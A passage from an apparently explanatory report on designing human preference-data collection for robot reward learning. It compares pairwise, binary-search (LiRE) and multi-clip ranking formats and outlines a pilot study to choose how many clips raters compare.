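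One of the researchers also gave 200 real answers with each method, on a task in which a robot presses a button. With the exponential formula, the robot succeeded 38% of the time with separate pairs, 41% with SeqRank and 78% with LiRE. With the linear formula, the figures were 43%, 74% and 91%. These results are encouraging, but the only rater had helped develop LiRE.

Binary search depends heavily on its first few answers. Suppose a new clip is better than all 15 in a list, but the rater wrongly says it is worse than the eighth. The search then looks only among the seven worst clips, and at least eight of the pairs taken from the list are wrong. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of simulated answers and found that LiRE lost less performance than separate pairs. Because they reversed answers at random, they did not test a rater who misjudges the same feature in every comparison.

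Each LiRE question also depends on the previous answer, so several raters cannot work on the same list at once. A team could give each rater a different list, but the lists would then need to share some clips so the team could check whether the raters used the same standard.

Binary search does not always save time compared with a direct ranking. Placing four clips by binary search takes 4.7 pairwise comparisons on average, so the rater views 9.3 clips, counting repeats. Ranking all four on one screen takes only four viewings. Direct ranking is faster if raters can do it reliably, but binary search is safer if β falls sharply when raters compare more than two clips at once.

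### A pilot to choose the number of clips

There is no direct experiment on trajectories to rely on, so a team would have to run its own pilot. Lambert says a typical contract for preference data lasts six weeks, with the first weeks set aside for calibration. The pilot could run during calibration, before the team commits most of its budget to one format.

In a suitable design, every rater would rank sets of two, three and four clips, in an order that varies between raters. The clips would come from the same collection, have the same length and appear in random positions. The system would record each clip's position, the full ranking, every replay and the time from the first clip to the final answer. It would leave out near-identical clips, which can distort the fitted β.

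The team needs to compare times within each rater, because some people work faster than others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times depend on the complexity of the task, and note that people often answer faster when they have a strong preference. If the sets of four contained more closely matched clips, they would take longer for a reason unrelated to the number of options. The average time is the right measure of cost, since a few very slow answers still use up paid time, but the team should exclude interruptions.

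Response times can also improve the learned reward. Kaufmann and colleagues treat each rater's faster answers as a sign of stronger preferences. In simulations, their method matched the standard method's performance with 61% to 83% of the data.

To measure repeat agreement, about a tenth of the sets should appear twice, well apart and with the options in different positions. The team would then compare agreement across the three set sizes, using pairs with similar reward gaps, and check for raters who favour one position.

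The team can estimate β for each K as the survey researchers did, using the same rewards for every K and setting β to 1 for pairs. It should also fit a separate β for each pick, in case only the lower ranks are noisy.

Suppose 20 raters each rank 60 pairs, 30 sets of three and 20 sets of four, drawn from clips with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With two-second clips, each rater would watch for about ten minutes, plus time for decisions and repeats. If the true β is 1 at every size, the ratio of β for three or four clips to β for pairs has a standard error of about 0.07. A pilot of this size could distinguish no change from the break-even values of 0.80 and 0.72, but it couldn't reliably show whether a ratio near break-even was above or below it. The calculation treats the rewards as known and all answers as independent, so a real pilot would be somewhat less precise.

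The team can then calculate the information rate for each size as

$$\frac{\beta_K^2\,I_K}{t_K}$$

where t_K is the measured average time. If the clips have similar rewards, I_K is 0.50, 1.17 and 1.92 for rankings of two, three and four. Otherwise, the team should calculate it from the fitted rewards. The table shows how this would work with invented results.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
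| Average time | 6 seconds | 11 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Fitted β | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Information per minute | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Here the team should choose rankings of three. Rankings of four give the most information per answer, 1.23 compared with 1.05 for three, but they take too long. The advantage of three over two is only 15%, so the team should calculate a margin of error by resampling whole raters. If the advantage is within that margin, the team might reasonably prefer pairs.

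The pilot should use clips from more than one stage of training. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that the stage of learning did not measurably affect response times for words once they accounted for list length. It may affect response times for clips of a robot, because the clips become harder to tell apart as the robot improves.

As a final check, the team could train one reward on an hour of pairwise answers and another on an hour of rankings, then test both on held-out pairs. Katkuri and colleagues used the same number of answers for every format, which favours larger queries if they take longer. Giving each format the same rater time would show whether the extra information in a ranking leads to a better reward.
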